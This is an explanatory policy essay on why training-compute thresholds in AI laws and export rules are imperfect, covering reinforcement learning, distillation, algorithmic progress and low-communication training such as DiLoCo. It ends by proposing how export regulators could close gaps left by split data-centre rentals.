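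Reinforcement learning can improve a model a great deal while adding little to the total computing power used to train it. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek said that turning DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1 took 147,000 H800 hours, about 5% of the time it had spent on DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported that scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, rose from 39.2% for V3 to 79.8% for R1. But the share can be much larger. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

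The computing power used in reinforcement learning is also harder to count, because the chips' arithmetic units are often idle while the model writes its attempts. If a developer assumes 40% utilisation for chips that average 5%, the chip-time method overstates that part of the total eightfold.

Training a model on a stronger model's output weakens the link further. In 2025, the s1 project, led by Niklas Muennighoff, fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and raised the AIME score from 27% to 57%. Most of the computing power behind that improvement went into Google's model. New York's legislature tried to cover such cases in the version of its bill passed in June 2025, which included models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, but the s1 run cost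 far less.

The count leaves out the computing power a model uses to answer. Making s1 keep reasoning when it would have stopped raised its AIME score from 50% to 57% without further training. A user with many chips can therefore get better results from a model than the developer's tests showed. The BIS rule handles this better than the safety laws do, because it limits access to chips for running models as well as for training them.

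Finally, training methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023. If compute needs kept halving at that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train then could be matched three years later with about 4.4 × 10²³.

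However, that rate may not apply to every model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested individual improvements at small scale and could explain only a small part of the estimated gain. Most of the gain it could account for came from replacing recurrent networks with transformers, and that gain grew with compute. Small developers may therefore have benefited much less than average. This is somewhat reassuring for regulators, but DeepSeek-V3 shows that a threshold can become outdated within a year of lawmakers agreeing on it.

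The EU law lets the Commission change its threshold for this reason. But repeatedly lowering it would bring in many developers whose models are no longer unusual, and leaving it unchanged would miss capable models. A threshold still works reasonably well as a first filter, because developers can estimate how much compute they will use before training starts, and the most capable models still tend to use the most. Regulators should then use tests of the finished model to decide how strict the rules are, as Heim and Koessler argued in their 2024 paper on training compute thresholds.

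### Training over slow connections

Calculating any of these totals requires finding the chips and knowing which ones work together. An older claim was that developers might not need AI chips at all. In 2019, researchers at Rice University and Intel presented SLIDE, a program that used hashing to find the few neurons that mattered for each input and skipped the rest. On a task with 670,000 possible answers, a 44-core processor trained the network in one hour, versus 3.5 hours on an NVIDIA V100.

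The result depended on an unusually large output layer, most of which the program could ignore. It didn't carry over to leading language models, which developers still train on accelerators. Mixture-of-experts models now also reduce computation in a similar way, but they skip whole blocks of weights, which suits matrix units better. Intel has since added matrix units to its server processors.

A more serious challenge comes from methods that train one model at several distant sites. In DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, the sites exchange updates far less often than in ordinary training:

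1. Every site starts from the same weights $\theta$.
2. Each site $i$ trains alone on its own data for $H$ steps, typically 500, and ends with weights $\theta_i$.
3. The sites average their changes, $\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (\theta - \theta_i)$, where $M$ is the number of sites.
4. They update the shared weights with momentum, which carries over part of the earlier changes, and start again:

$$v' = \mu v + \Delta, \qquad \theta' = \theta - \eta(\Delta + \mu v')$$

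Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and one site moves it to 0.90 and another to 0.80. The average decrease is 0.15. With DiLoCo's usual settings ($\mu$ = 0.9, $\eta$ = 0.7) and no earlier momentum, the shared weight drops by 0.7 × (0.15 + 0.9 × 0.15), or about 0.20, to 0.80. Momentum makes up for some of the progress that averaging would lose.

Suppose ten sites with 757 H100s each trained a model of DeepSeek-V3's size. Together they would take about 5.4 seconds per step. In ordinary 16-bit training, each site would have to send about 2.4 terabytes per step, or 450 GB/s. If the sites instead exchanged 4-bit changes to the model's weights every 500 steps, as a 2025 version called Streaming DiLoCo makes possible, each would send about 0.22 GB/s on average, which an ordinary 10-gigabit business line could carry. Each site would still need about 11 terabytes of memory to hold a full copy of the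 model and the data structures used to train it, but its 757 H100s have 60 terabytes.

Spreading training across distant sites seems to reduce efficiency only modestly. In 2024 the American startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The chips were busy 83% of the time, or 96% when all the sites were in the United States. In 2025 Charles and colleagues at Google tested models of up to 10 billion weights and found that using more sites made a model slightly worse, but less so for larger models.

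At 83% of normal speed, the ten sites could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about 17 days and reach 10²⁵ operations in 46. But no published run of this kind has used nearly as much computing power. One of the largest, *Covenant-72B* (2026), trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. By the formula above, that took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about an eighth of DeepSeek-V3's total and a twentieth of the EU threshold. The results at 10 billion weights are encouraging for anyone who wants to train this way, but they don't show that it works for a large mixture of experts.

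Low-communication training doesn't obviously get around the BIS rule as written. Sites that repeatedly synchronise one model share a workload and keep copies of the same data, so BIS could argue that they are linked. The definition easily fits commercial systems such as that of the cloud company WhiteFibre, which sells two data centres 83 kilometres apart as a single cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing similar connections between data centres because single sites run out of power and space.

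Enforcement is much harder when the customer is the one linking the data centres. Ten data centres in different countries might each rent 700 H100s to what looks like a different customer. Each would see a modest, steady flow of encrypted data and have no reason to know about the other nine. The exporter needs a licence only if it knows about the link, and asking each data centre about its customers wouldn't reveal it. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software could confirm where the chips are but not who is renting them.

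BIS could close most of this gap by applying the limit to each customer and its affiliates combined, across all data centres, and requiring operators to report large rentals to a common register. This would work without inspecting anyone's computations, though a determined buyer could still use shell companies to hide its identity, as chip smugglers already do.
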